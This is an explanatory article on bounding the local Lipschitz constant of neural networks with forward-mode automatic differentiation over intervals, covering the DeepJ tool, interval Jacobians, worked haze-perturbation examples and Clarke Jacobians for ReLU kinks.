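# Bounding the local Lipschitz constant of a neural network with forward-mode automatic differentiation over intervals

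## What is a local Lipschitz constant, and what does it take to bound one?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to the input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most five. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio within a given region, such as the set of images that differ from a particular photograph by a small amount per pixel. Researchers use upper bounds on the local constant to prove that a small disturbance cannot change a classifier's answer, and also in work on algorithmic fairness and privacy.

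One way to get an upper bound is to run automatic differentiation, which computes a program's derivatives along with its values, on intervals instead of single numbers. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepJ, a tool built on this idea. DeepJ combines the older methods of interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges, and dual numbers, which carry a derivative beside each value.

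### Global and local constants

Comparing changes requires a norm, a measure of the size of a vector, for the inputs and another for the outputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of the vector, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the constant of a function f over a region X for any such pair of norms:

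L(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all x ≠ y in X

The numerator uses the output norm, the denominator uses the input norm, and "sup" is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. L is the global Lipschitz constant if X is the whole input space, and a local one if X is smaller. A common choice of X is the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around an input, which is a box containing every input whose coordinates all lie within r of the original's.

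The region can also be a range of values for a single number. Laurel and colleagues study perturbation parameters, which control how an image is altered. Their haze parameter α turns a pixel of brightness x into (1 − α)x + α. A black pixel (x = 0) brightens at a rate of 1 per unit of haze, and a pale one (x = 0.8) at a rate of 0.2. For the function that applies haze and then runs the network, the Lipschitz constant measures how much the network's outputs can change per unit of haze.

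The global and local constants can differ widely even for a function of one variable. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which some networks apply to the input of each neuron, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which peaks at 1/4 where x = 0. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that 1/4 is the exact global constant, correcting an earlier published value of 1. Between x = 4 and x = 6, the curve is nearly flat. Its steepest slope there, at x = 4, is about 0.0177, so the local constant is about one fourteenth of the global one.

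Some functions have no global Lipschitz constant. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit, but its local constant on the interval from 0 to 1 is 2. Luo and colleagues report that dot-product attention, which transformer networks use to combine information from different positions in a text, also has no global constant.

A global Lipschitz constant has to bound the network's steepness everywhere in input space, including at inputs that resemble no real image. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes global bounds as typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a method for computing proven local bounds, which it reports are substantially tighter than those from global methods and close to the exact constant when the region is small.

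### From pairs of points to the Jacobian

The definition compares every pair of points in the region, which is an awkward thing to maximise. Derivatives reduce the problem to single points. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives at x, with one row per output and one column per input. For a differentiable function on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points),

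L(f, X) = sup ‖J(x)‖, over all x in X

Here ‖J‖ is the operator norm, the size of the largest output the matrix can produce from an input vector of size at most 1.

L equals the largest Jacobian norm because neither can exceed the other. Along the straight line from x to y, each tiny step changes the output by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step, so the total change is at most that norm times ‖x − y‖. Hence L cannot exceed the largest Jacobian norm. In the other direction, a derivative is the limit of the ratios in the definition as the two points approach each other. Those ratios never exceed L, so their limit cannot either, and the largest Jacobian norm is at most L.

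Luo and colleagues require the region to be convex, and the equality can fail without this condition. Suppose a function equals 0 between 0 and 1, equals 1 between 2 and 3, and is undefined elsewhere. Its derivative is zero throughout the region, but the ratio for two points on either side of the gap can come arbitrarily close to 1. Boxes and parameter ranges are convex, so they satisfy the condition. Many networks have kinks, where no single derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis extend the equality to these networks by replacing the derivative with a set of slopes.

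For two common norms the operator norm is easy to compute. Consider a Jacobian with rows (1, −2) and (3, 0.5).

- With the ℓ∞ norm on both sides, each input may move by up to 1 in either direction. The first output moves most when the inputs move in opposite directions, by 1 + 2 = 3. The second moves by up to 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The operator norm is 3.5, the largest row sum of absolute values.
- With the ℓ1 norm on both sides, the inputs share a total movement of 1, and the largest effect comes from spending all of it on one input. The first input moves the outputs by 1 + 3 = 4 in total and the second by 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The operator norm is 4, the largest column sum.

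The same matrix thus has two different norms, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless the norms used to define it are stated. Laurel and colleagues use ℓ∞ in all their experiments. With a single perturbation parameter, the Jacobian has one column, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries, which is the rate of change of the output that changes fastest.

### Turning a constant into a guarantee

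A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Suppose that the top two logits differ by g, and that no logit changes by more than L per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of size r can lower the top logit by at most Lr and raise any rival by at most Lr. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2Lr, and it stays positive as long as

r < g/(2L)

The predicted class cannot change within that distance. For example, if the lead is g = 3 and the constant is L = 20 per unit of haze, no haze level below 3/40 = 0.075 can change the prediction.

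A local constant applies only to inputs inside its region, so the guarantee must also stay within that region. If L = 20 holds for haze levels from 0 to 0.1, the guarantee up to 0.075 is valid. If L were 10 on the same range, the formula would give 0.15, but the guarantee would still end at 0.1. Extending it requires a constant for a wider range, and that constant may be larger.

The factor of 2 comes from using the ℓ∞ norm. Luo and colleagues prove a guaranteed distance of g/(2^(1−1/p) L) for the ℓp norms in general. For p = 1 this becomes g/L, because the ℓ1 norm limits the total change across all the logits, so the leader's fall and the rival's rise together can't exceed that limit. One can also bound the difference between two logits directly, which takes a separate constant for each rival class.

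### Why sampling does not give a bound

The guarantee above requires an upper bound on L. We can estimate L by computing the gradient at many points in the region and keeping the largest norm, but this gives only a lower bound, because L is the supremum of the gradient norm over all points.

The shortfall can be large. Jordan and Dimakis measured it over ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1 on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They computed the true constant with their exact solver. The largest sampled gradient was 42% below the true constant on average, and 33% below it on a second network trained on synthetic data. If L is 42% too low, the formula g/(2L) gives a safe distance 1.7 times as large as the true constant would give.

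CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, makes a more refined estimate from the same samples by fitting a statistical distribution to the gradient norms and extrapolating to its upper end. In the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, its estimate was 37% too low on the digit network and 28% too high on the synthetic one, so a user cannot tell in which direction a given estimate errs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, reports that SLOPE, an older estimator based on sampled slopes, marked distances as safe that were well above those at which attacks had already changed the classification.

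Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a case where sampling can fail for any fixed number of samples. He places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. The staircase rounds each input to one of, say, 255 levels per unit, which hardly affects the predictions, and short steep ramps join its flat steps so that the Lipschitz constant stays finite. On the flat steps the gradient is zero. In a one-variable version where the ramps take up a fraction δ of the width, a random point lands on a ramp with probability δ, and the ramps have slope 1/δ. If δ is one in a million, a thousand samples all miss the ramps 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of zero, although the staircase makes the function a million times steeper at the ramps.

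This function is contrived, and someone who knew about the staircase could remove it. Goodfellow replies that rounding in a computer can produce a similar effect without warning, when a sigmoid neuron becomes so flat that the computer records its slope as exactly zero. In his words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Sampling is still useful for checking a proven upper bound. If sampling finds a slope of 8 and the proof gives 10, the true constant lies between them and the proven bound is at most 25% too high.

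A sound upper bound has to hold for every input in the region. A program can't check them all, so it has to compute a range for each operation in the function that contains every value the operation could produce. If this analysis shows that an entry of the Jacobian always lies between −2 and 5, its absolute value is at most 5. Adding up these maxima along each row and taking the largest sum gives an upper bound on the ℓ∞ operator norm everywhere in the region. If the ranges are too wide, the bound is too high and the guaranteed distance too short, but the guarantee is still true.

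### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic produces such enclosures mechanically. It replaces each number by an interval [a, b] and each operation by a rule that returns an interval containing every possible result:

- Sum: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Difference: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- Product: [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- Increasing function: φ([a, b]) = [φ(a), φ(b)]. Laurel and colleagues use this rule for tanh, another S-shaped function common in networks.

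If x lies in [1, 2] and y in [−1, 3], then x + y lies in [0, 5]. The four products of endpoints are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so xy lies in [−2, 6].

The same rules can bound the local Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid between 4 and 6. The sigmoid is increasing, so σ(x) lies in [0.9820, 0.9975]. By the difference rule, 1 − σ(x) lies in [0.0025, 0.0180]. The slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) therefore lies in the product of these two intervals, whose upper end is 0.0179. The bound is slightly larger than the exact constant, 0.0177, because the product rule multiplies the largest σ(x) by the largest 1 − σ(x), and no single x attains both.

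That calculation started from a formula for the slope. Writing out such a formula for a network with thousands of neurons is impractical, so the derivative has to be computed from the program that evaluates the network.

### Dual numbers

A dual number a + bε holds a value a and its derivative b. The symbol ε obeys the rule ε² = 0, much as the imaginary unit obeys i² = −1. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the idea to Clifford in 1871. Addition works part by part. Multiplication follows from expanding the brackets:

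(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε + bdε²

The last term vanishes, and the coefficient of ε is given by the product rule. For a differentiable function φ, the rule is φ(a + bε) = φ(a) + φ′(a)b ε. This is the chain rule, since it multiplies φ′(a) by b, the derivative of the argument.

To differentiate a program at a point, one attaches the derivative 1 to the input and 0 to every constant, then runs the program as usual. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) gives the example f(x) = 5x + 3 at x = 4. The input is 4 + 1ε and the result is 23 + 5ε, where 23 is the value and 5 is the slope. Squaring that result gives 529 + 230ε, and 230 is the slope of (5x + 3)² at x = 4.

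These derivatives contain no truncation error, as *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) states. The familiar alternative, dividing the change in output by a small change h in the input, generally gives only an approximation. The rules also apply to compositions of any length, so a program built from sums, products and elementary functions returns the derivative of the whole composition.

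This procedure is called forward mode because it computes derivatives in the same order as the program computes its values, from inputs to outputs. When there are several inputs, a single run sets the derivative of one input to 1 and the others to 0. The run then gives one column of the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to that input.

Reverse mode first runs the program and stores the intermediate values, then applies the chain rule from an output back to the inputs (*Parallel Dual-Numbers Reverse AD*, 2022). One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to all inputs. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, is a special case of reverse mode.

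Ordinary automatic differentiation, in forward or reverse mode, computes the derivative at a single point. For example, evaluating the sigmoid at 4 + 1ε gives 0.982 + 0.0177ε. The coefficient of ε is the exact slope at x = 4, up to rounding, but it does not bound the slope at x = 3.9.

### Tightness, running time and coverage

Methods for bounding the local constant differ in how close they come to the true value, how long they run and which functions they apply to, and improving one of these usually worsens another. On the digit network of Jordan and Dimakis, exact computation, which is intractable in general, took 69 seconds on average. Multiplying the norms of the layers took less than a millisecond but gave a bound more than three times the true constant. FastLip, which uses bounds on which neurons can change state within the region, took about two milliseconds and gave a bound 63% above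 the true constant.

Coverage is harder to quantify, but a method can't be used at all on a function or norm it doesn't cover. The exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis works only on networks with ReLU neurons, which output max(0, x), and some of the other estimators in their comparison work only for the ℓ2 norm. DeepJ handles sums, products, quotients, smooth functions and continuous branches in any combination, so it can analyse an image rotation and the network that classifies the result as one function.

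## How does forward-mode differentiation over intervals bound a derivative?

Running a program on dual numbers gives its derivative at one point, and running it on intervals gives a range for its values over a region. Forward-mode differentiation over intervals combines the two. It replaces each number in the program by a dual interval,

[a, b] + [c, d]ε

in which [a, b] contains every value that the quantity takes in the region and [c, d] contains every derivative. A single run from inputs to outputs gives an interval for the derivative of each output. The larger absolute endpoint of that interval limits how fast the output can change. The rules that follow are for smooth functions. Functions with kinks, such as ReLU, min and max, need one more rule.

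### Arithmetic on dual intervals

Laurel and colleagues start from the rules for dual numbers and replace each operation on numbers with its interval version. Let U + U′ε and V + V′ε be two dual intervals, where U, U′, V and V′ are intervals.

- Sum: (U + V) + (U′ + V′)ε
- Difference: (U − V) + (U′ − V′)ε
- Product: UV + (UV′ + U′V)ε
- Quotient: U/V + ((U′V − UV′)/V²)ε

The coefficients of ε follow the rules of calculus. Interval division multiplies by the reciprocal, so [a, b]/[c, d] = [a, b] · [1/d, 1/c], and requires a divisor that does not contain zero. If the divisor contains zero, DeepJ returns the set of all possible derivatives, which is sound but gives no useful bound.

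Take the product x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 0.25. Here x is [0, 0.25] + [1, 1]ε and 1 − x is [0.75, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The derivative part of the product is

[0, 0.25] · [−1, −1] + [1, 1] · [0.75, 1] = [−0.25, 0] + [0.75, 1] = [0.5, 1]

The true derivative, 1 − 2x, covers exactly this interval. The value part is less tight, because the product rule gives [0, 0.25] although x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.1875 on this range.

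For the quotient, consider the contrast adjustment that Laurel and colleagues apply to images. Before clipping the result to lie between 0 and 1, it turns a pixel x into (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α), where α is the strength of the adjustment. Let x = 0.95 and let α range over [0, 0.1]. The numerator is [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε and the denominator is [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The quotient rule gives the derivative part

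([−0.5, −0.45] + [0.9, 0.95]) / [0.81, 1] = [0.4, 0.5] / [0.81, 1] = [0.4, 0.617]

The exact derivative is 0.45/(1 − α)², which ranges from 0.45 to 0.556. The computed interval contains that range and extends past it at both ends.

The same containment holds for every program made of these operations. In an ordinary dual-number run at any point in the region, let two intermediate quantities have values u and v, which lie in U and V, and derivatives u′ and v′, which lie in U′ and V′. The derivative of their product, uv′ + u′v, then lies in UV′ + U′V, because interval operations contain every result of combining members of their operands. The same reasoning applies to the other operations. The inputs lie in their intervals and each operation preserves containment, so the output derivatives lie in theirs. Since the point was arbitrary, the final intervals bound the derivatives over the whole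 region.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can still break the guarantee by moving an endpoint inward past a true value. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials on numerical methods, prevents this by moving each lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up by one unit in the last place. For a sum of k products, it widens the result by k such units. DeepJ offers a similar option, and Laurel and colleagues found that using it changed their bounds by less than one part in ten billion.

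### Rules for the layers of a network

A feedforward network alternates between affine layers and activations. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. An activation then applies a fixed function, such as tanh, to each neuron separately.

The affine rule is easiest to state in terms of centres and radii. The interval with centre c and radius r is [c − r, c + r]. Multiplying it by a weight w moves the centre to wc and changes the radius to |w|r, and adding intervals adds their centres and their radii. For a vector of intervals with centres c and radii r in the value part, and c′ and r′ in the derivative part, the layer therefore gives:

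- Values: centre Wc + b, radius |W|r
- Derivatives: centre Wc′, radius |W|r′

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The bias is constant, so it does not affect the derivative. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −2) and the derivatives of its inputs lie in [0, 2] and [1, 3]. The centres are 1 and 2, and both radii are 1. The output interval has centre 1 − 4 = −3 and radius 1 + 2 = 3, so the neuron's derivative lies in [−6, 0]. A convolutional layer is also affine and follows the same rule.

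A smooth activation φ turns U + U′ε into

φ(U) + φ′(U) · U′ε

where φ(U) is the range of φ over the value interval and φ′(U) is the range of its slope there. This is the chain rule with intervals in place of numbers. The value part feeds into the derivative part because it determines which slopes are possible. A narrow value interval allows only a few slopes and keeps the derivative interval narrow. The derivative part never affects the value part.

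If φ is increasing, as tanh, the sigmoid and softplus are, computing φ(U) takes only two evaluations, one at each endpoint of U. Softplus is log(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. Its slope is the sigmoid, which is also increasing, so the slope's values at the two endpoints give its range over U.

The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which peaks at 1 where the input is zero and falls on either side. If the value interval lies on one side of zero, the slopes at its endpoints give the exact range. Suppose instead that the interval straddles zero, with tanh ranging over [−0.5, 0.5]. Multiplying this interval by itself gives [−0.25, 0.25], and subtracting that from 1 gives slopes of up to 1.25, which tanh never reaches. This happens because the rule for multiplying intervals treats the two factors as unrelated, so it allows a negative square. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* corrects the square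 to [0, 0.25], and the slope range becomes [0.75, 1]. Its rule for the sine function similarly takes the values at the endpoints and adjusts them if a peak or trough lies between.

### Seeding the inputs and filling the Jacobian

As in ordinary forward mode, each run differentiates with respect to one input. The run for input j sets that input's derivative part to [1, 1] and every other input's to [0, 0], a step called seeding. Constants such as weights have a single value and zero derivative, so a weight w is written as [w, w] + [0, 0]ε.

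The value parts describe the region and are the same in every run. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius r around an image, each pixel xᵢ has the value part [xᵢ − r, xᵢ + r]. A pixel with a seed of [0, 0] still ranges over its whole interval, so the run bounds the derivative with respect to input j at every point in the ball.

At the end of the run, the derivative parts of the outputs form column j of the interval Jacobian. Computing the whole matrix takes one run per input, so one run is enough when there is a single perturbation parameter.

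A small network with two inputs shows the assembly. It comes from Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, who use it to illustrate second derivatives. All its weights have a size of about 0.707. Rounded to that figure, the network computes

h₁ = softplus(0.707(x₁ + x₂)), h₂ = softplus(0.707(x₂ − x₁))

y₁ = 0.707(h₁ − h₂), y₂ = 0.707(h₁ + h₂)

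and both inputs range over [0, 1]. The input to h₁ lies in [0, 1.414], where the slope of softplus lies in [0.500, 0.804]. The input to h₂ lies in [−0.707, 0.707], where the slope lies in [0.330, 0.670].

Seeding x₁ gives the two softplus inputs the derivatives 0.707 and −0.707. Multiplying by the slope ranges gives [0.354, 0.569] for h₁ and [−0.474, −0.233] for h₂. The output layer then gives [0.415, 0.737] for y₁ and [−0.085, 0.237] for y₂. Seeding x₂ changes the sign of the derivative of h₂ and leaves the rest of the calculation as it was. The two runs produce this interval Jacobian:

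| | with respect to x₁ | with respect to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | [0.415, 0.737] | [−0.085, 0.237] |
| y₂ | [−0.085, 0.237] | [0.415, 0.737] |

### From the interval Jacobian to a Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz bound is the operator norm of the matrix obtained by replacing each interval in the Jacobian with its magnitude, the larger absolute value of its two endpoints. In the example, the magnitudes are 0.737 and 0.237. Each row sums to 0.974, so the outputs can change by at most 0.974 per unit change in the input, with both measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Each column also sums to 0.974, so the ℓ1 bound is the same.

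Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) use the same conversion in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*. They build the interval Jacobian backwards from the output layer and take its largest row sum of magnitudes, which gives a proven local Lipschitz constant on any box.

For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, this conversion adds no overestimate of its own. Both norms depend only on the absolute values of the entries and never decrease as those values grow. Setting every entry to the endpoint with the larger absolute value therefore gives a matrix that belongs to the interval Jacobian and has the largest norm of any matrix in it. Any overestimate comes from matrices in the interval Jacobian that the network never produces. Here, they make the interval bound 21% too high. At any input, the row sum of the network's true Jacobian equals the larger of the two softplus slopes,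 which never exceeds 0.804.

The ℓ2 operator norm also depends on the signs of the entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every vector by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Taking absolute values changes the −1 to 1, and the new matrix maps (1, 1) to (2, 2), a stretch of 2. The resulting bound is 41% too high, even though the original entries were known exactly. It is still sound, because taking absolute values never lowers the ℓ2 norm.

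The largest ℓ2 norm within the interval Jacobian occurs at a matrix whose entries are all endpoints of their intervals. One could search these matrices directly, but k entries allow up to 2ᵏ of them. A network with 784 inputs and ten outputs has 7,840 entries, which makes checking every matrix infeasible. A bound that takes less computation keeps the signs of the interval centres. If C is the matrix of centres and R the matrix of radii, then no matrix in the interval Jacobian has an ℓ2 norm above ‖C‖₂ + ‖R‖₂. If the interval Jacobian contains only the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), all radii are zero and the bound equals the exact norm, √2. As the intervals widen, ‖R‖₂ grows and the bound loosens.

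The difficulty disappears when the network has a single output or a single input, because the Jacobian is then one row or one column, and the length of a vector doesn't depend on the signs of its entries. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) give the rule for networks with one output. If the disturbance is measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient is measured in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The gradient's norm is therefore the sum of the absolute derivatives for an ℓ∞ disturbance, and the gradient's ordinary length for an ℓ2 disturbance.

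The shape of the region can loosen the bound too. Intervals describe boxes, so an ℓ2 ball of radius r must be enclosed in a box with sides of length 2r. With 784 input dimensions, the corners of that box lie 28r from the centre, because √784 = 28, so the bound also covers many points outside the ball. An ℓ1 ball has the same problem, but an ℓ∞ ball does not, because it is already a box.

### A worked example: haze on two pixels

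Laurel and colleagues introduce DeepJ with a two-pixel image, a small tanh network and the contrast adjustment described above. Replacing contrast with haze keeps every step smooth. The pixels are 0.95 and 0.2, and the haze level α lies in [0, 0.1]. The haze formula (1 − α)x + α turns them into

p₁ = 0.95 + 0.05α, p₂ = 0.2 + 0.8α

The network has two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = tanh(p₁ + p₂), h₂ = tanh(p₁ − p₂)

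y₁ = tanh(h₁ + h₂), y₂ = tanh(h₁ − h₂)

Only α varies, so it gets the seed [1, 1], and one run gives the whole interval Jacobian. The run proceeds as follows, with figures rounded to four decimals:

| Quantity | Values | Derivatives with respect to α |
|---|---|---|
| α | [0, 0.1] | [1, 1] |
| p₁ | [0.95, 0.955] | [0.05, 0.05] |
| p₂ | [0.2, 0.28] | [0.8, 0.8] |
| p₁ + p₂ | [1.15, 1.235] | [0.85, 0.85] |
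| p₁ − p₂ | [0.67, 0.755] | [−0.75, −0.75] |
| h₁ | [0.8178, 0.8440] | [0.2445, 0.2816] |
| h₂ | [0.5850, 0.6381] | [−0.4933, −0.4446] |
| h₁ + h₂ | [1.4027, 1.4821] | [−0.2489, −0.1630] |
| h₁ − h₂ | [0.1796, 0.2590] | [0.6891, 0.7749] |
| y₁ | [0.8859, 0.9019] | [−0.0535, −0.0304] |
| y₂ | [0.1777, 0.2534] | [0.6448, 0.7505] |

Every derivative before the first tanh is a single number, because haze and the first layer are both affine in α. The derivatives become intervals at tanh, because its slope varies over the input interval. For h₁, the input lies in [1.15, 1.235], where the slope falls from 0.3313 to 0.2876. Multiplying by 0.85 gives [0.2445, 0.2816]. For h₂, the input lies in [0.67, 0.755] and the slope in [0.5928, 0.6578]. Multiplying by −0.75 reverses the order of the endpoints and gives [−0.4933, −0.4446].

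The interval for the derivative of h₁ − h₂ pairs the lowest derivative of h₁ with the highest of h₂, and the reverse:

[0.2445 + 0.4446, 0.2816 + 0.4933] = [0.6891, 0.7749]

The values of h₁ − h₂ lie in [0.1796, 0.2590], close to the centre of the tanh curve, so the slope is high, between 0.9358 and 0.9684. The derivative of y₂ therefore lies between 0.9358 × 0.6891 = 0.6448 and 0.9684 × 0.7749 = 0.7505. For y₁, the sum h₁ + h₂ is much larger, so the slope is only between 0.1866 and 0.2151 and the derivative is small.

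The magnitudes in the single column are 0.0535 and 0.7505, and the larger is the ℓ∞ bound on the local Lipschitz constant, about 0.75 per unit of haze. The exact derivative of y₂ falls from 0.705 at α = 0 to 0.689 at α = 0.1, so the true constant is 0.705 and the bound is 6% too high. Part of the excess arises because h₁ and h₂ change fastest at opposite ends of the haze range, but the interval calculation adds their extremes as if both occurred at the same haze level.

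The derivative interval is entirely negative for y₁ and entirely positive for y₂, so y₁ falls and y₂ rises over the whole range of haze. If the outputs are class scores, y₁ leads y₂ by 0.896 − 0.181 = 0.715 without haze. The formula from the previous section gives a safe distance of 0.715/(2 × 0.7505) = 0.48. This exceeds the analysed range, so the prediction is guaranteed not to change up to α = 0.1. The guarantee stops there because the derivative bound was computed only for that range.

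The form of the haze formula affects the result. In the original form, (1 − α)x + α, the parameter α appears twice, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. The interval for p₁ would then be [0.855, 1.05] instead of [0.95, 0.955]. The derivative of p₁ would still be exactly 0.05, but the wider interval would allow a wider range of tanh slopes in the next layer.

Shrinking the region reduces the excess. For α in [0, 0.05], the same calculation bounds the derivative of y₂ by 0.728. The true maximum is again 0.705, so halving the range cuts the excess from 0.045 to 0.023. Gründler and colleagues prove more generally that, for differentiable activations, the width of the widest entry in their interval Jacobian is at most a constant times a power of the width of the box. The entry's width therefore shrinks to zero as the box shrinks to a point.

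### Where the method comes from

Forward-mode differentiation and interval arithmetic are both old, and researchers have combined them several times. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) dates forward mode to 1965–1970 and reverse mode to 1976–1980. The later paper by Laurel and colleagues cites 1996 work by Bendtsen and Stauning for automatic differentiation on intervals. *Moore* (2018) describes a general-purpose C++ interval library that works with a companion tool for forward differentiation. The tool carries pairs of values and derivatives and accepts intervals as arguments.

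Some of this work used derivatives to get better bounds on values. Chapoutot (*Interval Slopes as a Numerical Abstract Domain for Floating-Point Variables*, 2010) wanted to bound the variables in control software for embedded systems. He gives interval rules for sums, products, quotients and square roots, with the same seeds of [1, 1] and [0, 0]. His analysis uses a variant due to Krawczyk and Neumaier, which bounds slopes from a fixed point z, (f(x) − f(z))/(x − z), instead of derivatives. For a product, this variant uses the range of only one factor and the value of the other at z, so its intervals are narrower.

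Slopes from a fixed point z do not bound the Lipschitz constant, however, because they leave out pairs of points that do not include z. For x² on [0, 2] with z = 1, the slopes are x + 1 and lie in [1, 3]. The derivative reaches 4 at x = 2, so the Lipschitz constant on the interval is 4.

A more abstract line of work came from domain theory, which models computation as a series of increasingly accurate approximations. In 2004, Edalat and Lieutier used domain theory to develop a differential calculus for functions of one variable, which Edalat and others later extended to several variables. According to Laurel and colleagues, these extensions allowed only one output, did not support division, and came with no implementation. A 2013 programming language by Di Gianantonio and Edalat required every Lipschitz constant to be below 1, so it cannot be used to measure Lipschitz constants.

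DeepJ followed in January 2022. It has none of these limits and runs on networks with tens of thousands of neurons. Zhou and colleagues connect DeepJ to the older theory by placing it within their own domain-theoretic framework. They use the fact that Edalat's derivative coincides with Clarke's generalised gradient, the set of slopes that replaces the derivative at a kink. Their own algorithm computes local Lipschitz constants to any desired accuracy for differentiable networks, but they class it among the methods that do not scale.

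In October 2022, Laurel and colleagues extended the approach to derivatives of any order. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* passes a value and its first two derivatives through a tanh network as three intervals to bound the second derivative over a whole subinterval.

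## How are ReLU kinks and branches handled?

The dual-interval rules multiply by a slope at every activation. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but it has a kink at 0, where no derivative exists. Min, max, absolute value and any image filter that clips brightness to a fixed range also have kinks.

Ordinary automatic differentiation uses a single number for the slope at a kink. Laurel and colleagues note that existing frameworks return an arbitrary value between 0 and 1 for the slope of ReLU at 0. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, returns 0. That choice can produce a wrong derivative even for a function without a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has a slope of 1, but PyTorch computes 2 at x = 0. The computed slope can also be too low. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x too, but the same choice gives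 it a slope of 0 at x = 0. DeepJ avoids the problem by using a set of slopes at a kink instead of a single number.

### The Clarke Jacobian

The Clarke Jacobian of a function f at a point x is a set of matrices. To find it, one approaches x through points where f has an ordinary Jacobian and collects every limit that those Jacobians can have:

∂f(x) = co{ lim J(xₖ) : xₖ → x, and J(xₖ) exists for every k }

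Here "co" is the convex hull, which contains the limits and all their weighted averages. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so there are always points near x where it is differentiable.

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is the interval [0, 1]. For |x| at 0, it is [−1, 1]. For max(x₁, x₂) at a point where x₁ = x₂, the nearby Jacobians are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the Clarke Jacobian is their convex hull, which consists of all rows (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1. Wherever the derivative exists and is continuous, the Clarke Jacobian contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

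Jordan and Dimakis prove that the Clarke Jacobian can replace the ordinary one in the formula for the Lipschitz constant:

L(f, X) = sup ‖G‖, over all G in ∂f(x) and all x in X

The theorem covers Lipschitz functions with any number of outputs and any pair of norms. It is stated for open sets, but the region must also be convex, as in the smooth case.

The argument for smooth functions uses the line segment between two points, but with ReLU that segment may run along a kink. Shifting it slightly gives a parallel segment on which the function is differentiable almost everywhere, and the output changes by nearly the same amount along both. Taking the convex hull in the Clarke Jacobian does not raise the supremum of the norm, because the norm of a weighted average of matrices is at most the largest of their norms. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the Clarke slopes range from 0 to 1, and the largest slope,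 1, equals the Lipschitz constant.

### Why the rules of calculus become inclusions

For ordinary derivatives, the derivative of a sum equals the sum of the derivatives. For Clarke Jacobians, only an inclusion holds:

∂(f + g)(x) ⊆ ∂f(x) + ∂g(x)

The right-hand side contains every sum of one member from each set. In Jordan and Dimakis's example at x = 0, the term 2x contributes the slope 2, and −ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each contribute [−1, 0]. The sum is [0, 2], although the only true slope is 1. The rule treats the slopes of the two ReLUs as independent, but exactly one ReLU is active at every nonzero x.

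The product and quotient rules are inclusions for the same reason. Even stacking two outputs can enlarge the set. At x = 0, the function (ReLU(x), ReLU(x)) has only slope pairs of the form (t, t), while stacking the two Clarke Jacobians allows any pair of numbers from [0, 1]. The chain rule is exact if the outer function is smooth and has a single input, as tanh does, but it may give only an inclusion if the outer function has a kink, as when ReLU is applied to an earlier layer's output.

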